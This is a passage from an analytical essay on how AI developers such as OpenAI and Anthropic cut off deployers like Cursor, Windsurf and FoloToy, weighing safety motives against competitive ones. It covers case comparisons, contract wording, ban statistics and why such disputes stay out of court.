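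Still, a wish to hurt a rival would not alone explain the December agreement, which gives that rival a better product than it had in August. OpenAI may have got the protections it wanted, and it may also have wanted the revenue. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI hoped to raise its sales before listing on the stock market, and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres, but neither is confirmed. The revenue may have been modest, since Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of the editor's model traffic at around 5%, though he had an obvious interest in making the loss sound small.

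Little changed in August besides Cursor's owner, which makes this case useful for understanding what makes terms tight. Cursor had the same users and the same OpenAI models on August 13 as on August 15, so uncertainty about those models can't explain why OpenAI decided to withdraw them. The new owner's different interests were enough to prompt that decision. OpenAI's refusal to supply future models is harder to interpret, because Astra was new as well as powerful, and OpenAI cited the extra accountability that came with it.

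### Windsurf

Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier, with less warning. Windsurf made a code editor much like Cursor, and in spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. In June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting partners.

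Neither reason was about safety, and Anthropic didn't claim that either was. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and Cognition bought the company instead. Windsurf then regained access to the Claude models, although its product had not become any safer in those weeks.

In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools while preparing to launch GPT-5. It made an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which let Anthropic stop a competitor from using its product while still letting outsiders test the model.

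| Case | Trigger | Who found the problem | Time to action | Developer's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy, November 2025 | Dangerous and sexual answers in a toy | Consumer group | About a day after publication | Suspension | Toy on sale again about ten days later, apparently with newer OpenAI models |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Purchase by a rival's owner | The purchase was public | Two weeks after the purchase | 76 days' notice and no new models | Extension, then a new agreement that includes Astra |
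| Windsurf, June 2025 | Expected purchase by a rival | Press reports | About a month after the reports | Cut most direct capacity at under five days' notice | Access returned once a different buyer took over |
| OpenAI's use of Claude, August 2025 | Alleged breach of terms by a rival | Anthropic | Not public | Revoked access, except for benchmarking and safety tests | Not public |

### Wording that would tell the motives apart

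A contract with one broad termination right lets the developer use it for any reason and call it safety. The bank's contract with Anthropic works this way, since Anthropic can end it without a reason on 30 days' notice. Two separate rights with different conditions would make the developer's motive easier to see. An invented clause might read:

> Developer may suspend Customer on safety grounds by written notice that names the product, the harm and the evidence. The suspension will cover only that product. Developer will restore access within five business days after a tester acceptable to both parties reports that the problem no longer occurs. If Customer comes under new ownership, Developer may instead end this agreement on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

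Under this clause, a developer that wanted to cut off a competitor would gain little from claiming a safety problem, because it would have to produce evidence and the competitor could regain access by fixing the problem. It would do better to use the ownership right, which would give the competitor three months to find another model. Anthropic would have had to point to a danger to cut Windsurf's capacity with less than five days' notice. In FoloToy's case, OpenAI would have had plenty of evidence to support its notice, and an outside tester would have had to examine the bear before it returned.

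The Cursor case would still be difficult. OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX might do, so it had no evidence of harm to put in a notice. If the contract had allowed termination only for a proven danger, OpenAI would have had to keep serving an owner it distrusted. That worry can be a legitimate safety concern, because a new owner may care less about misuse than the old one. But then the ownership right again serves both purposes, and nobody can tell from its use alone which one the developer had in mind.

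The contract could deal with this by requiring the developer to name the safeguards that would persuade it to stay, such as an audit or a ban on using outputs for training. A developer worried about misuse should be willing to stay if the new owner accepts them, while one that wants to weaken a competitor would ask for something no competitor could accept. In its agreement with SpaceX, OpenAI looks more like a developer worried about misuse, though a high enough price could also have persuaded it to stay with a competitor it still distrusted.

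### What the ban figures count

Developers publish reports on the misuse they stop, but these mostly describe attackers rather than business customers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that violated its policies. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described, among other cases, a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Neither report gives the number of suspended businesses that built products on the models.

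The total number of banned accounts would not show how these rights have been used either. If Anthropic suspended the bank, the bank would count as one account, even though its assistant might have a million users. A fraudster who opened 50 accounts with stolen cards would count as 50. When the bank itself blocks a customer for writing phishing emails, the block does not appear in any developer's figures, even though it is the action that best fits the problem.

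OpenAI's claim that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer is hard to check without separate numbers for deployers. FoloToy could be one of hundreds of suspended deployers or one of very few.

### Why these disputes don't reach court

There seems to be no public court decision in a dispute between a developer and a deployer over who should have tested a model, monitored its use or stopped it. The lawsuits over Claude's military use come closest, but they concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, not a breach of safety duties.

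Standard terms can discourage customers from suing over a mistaken suspension. Suppose Anthropic suspends a bank by mistake, the bank loses $5 million, and its contract caps Anthropic's liability at a year's fees of $600,000. If a case costs $400,000 and has a 50% chance of success, the bank can expect to recover at most $300,000, so it would lose money on average by suing. Anthropic's actual terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension, which makes a claim even less attractive.

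A developer has little reason to sue either. If the bank neglects its testing, Anthropic would have trouble proving what the neglect cost it, and can switch off the bank's access instead. If a dispute goes further, the arbitration and confidentiality clauses in the standard terms will usually keep it private.

Injured people who aren't users haven't accepted those arbitration clauses, so their lawsuits are more likely to make the arrangements public. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's death. In May 2025, a judge allowed claims against Google to proceed, including one that it was liable as a component supplier. The case could have led to a ruling on how the two companies shared responsibility, but they agreed to settle in January 2026.

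A breach can also come to light by accident. Musk made his admission about xAI in sworn testimony in spring 2026, in his own lawsuit against OpenAI over its nonprofit mission. Four months later, OpenAI cited the admission as a reason to end a contract with a different company. Without Musk's testimony, the public would have had much less information for judging OpenAI's complaint.

### Breaches that nobody hears about

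The public cases are therefore a misleading sample. Suppose deployers break a developer's rules 1,000 times in a year, and the developer notices 200 of these breaches. It sends a private warning in 150 cases, takes no action in 40 and suspends the customer in ten. Two of the suspensions become public. The developer has suspended the customer in 1% of all breaches and 5% of those it noticed, but someone who reads the news would see two breaches that both led to suspension, and might conclude that the developer always suspends customers who break its rules.

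Needless suspensions can go unreported just as lenient decisions can, because a small business that a developer cuts off unfairly may have no journalist to call and no money for arbitration. Researchers who study loans have a much fuller record, because public companies often have to disclose when a lender waives a covenant. If a developer excuses the deploying bank for a missed test, neither company has to disclose it.

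The public record is incomplete even for the well-known cases. The best evidence that OpenAI restored FoloToy's access is a list of models on the toymaker's website. OpenAI's decision not to cut off Cursor on November 12 was reported only because the company had announced the deadline 11 weeks earlier.
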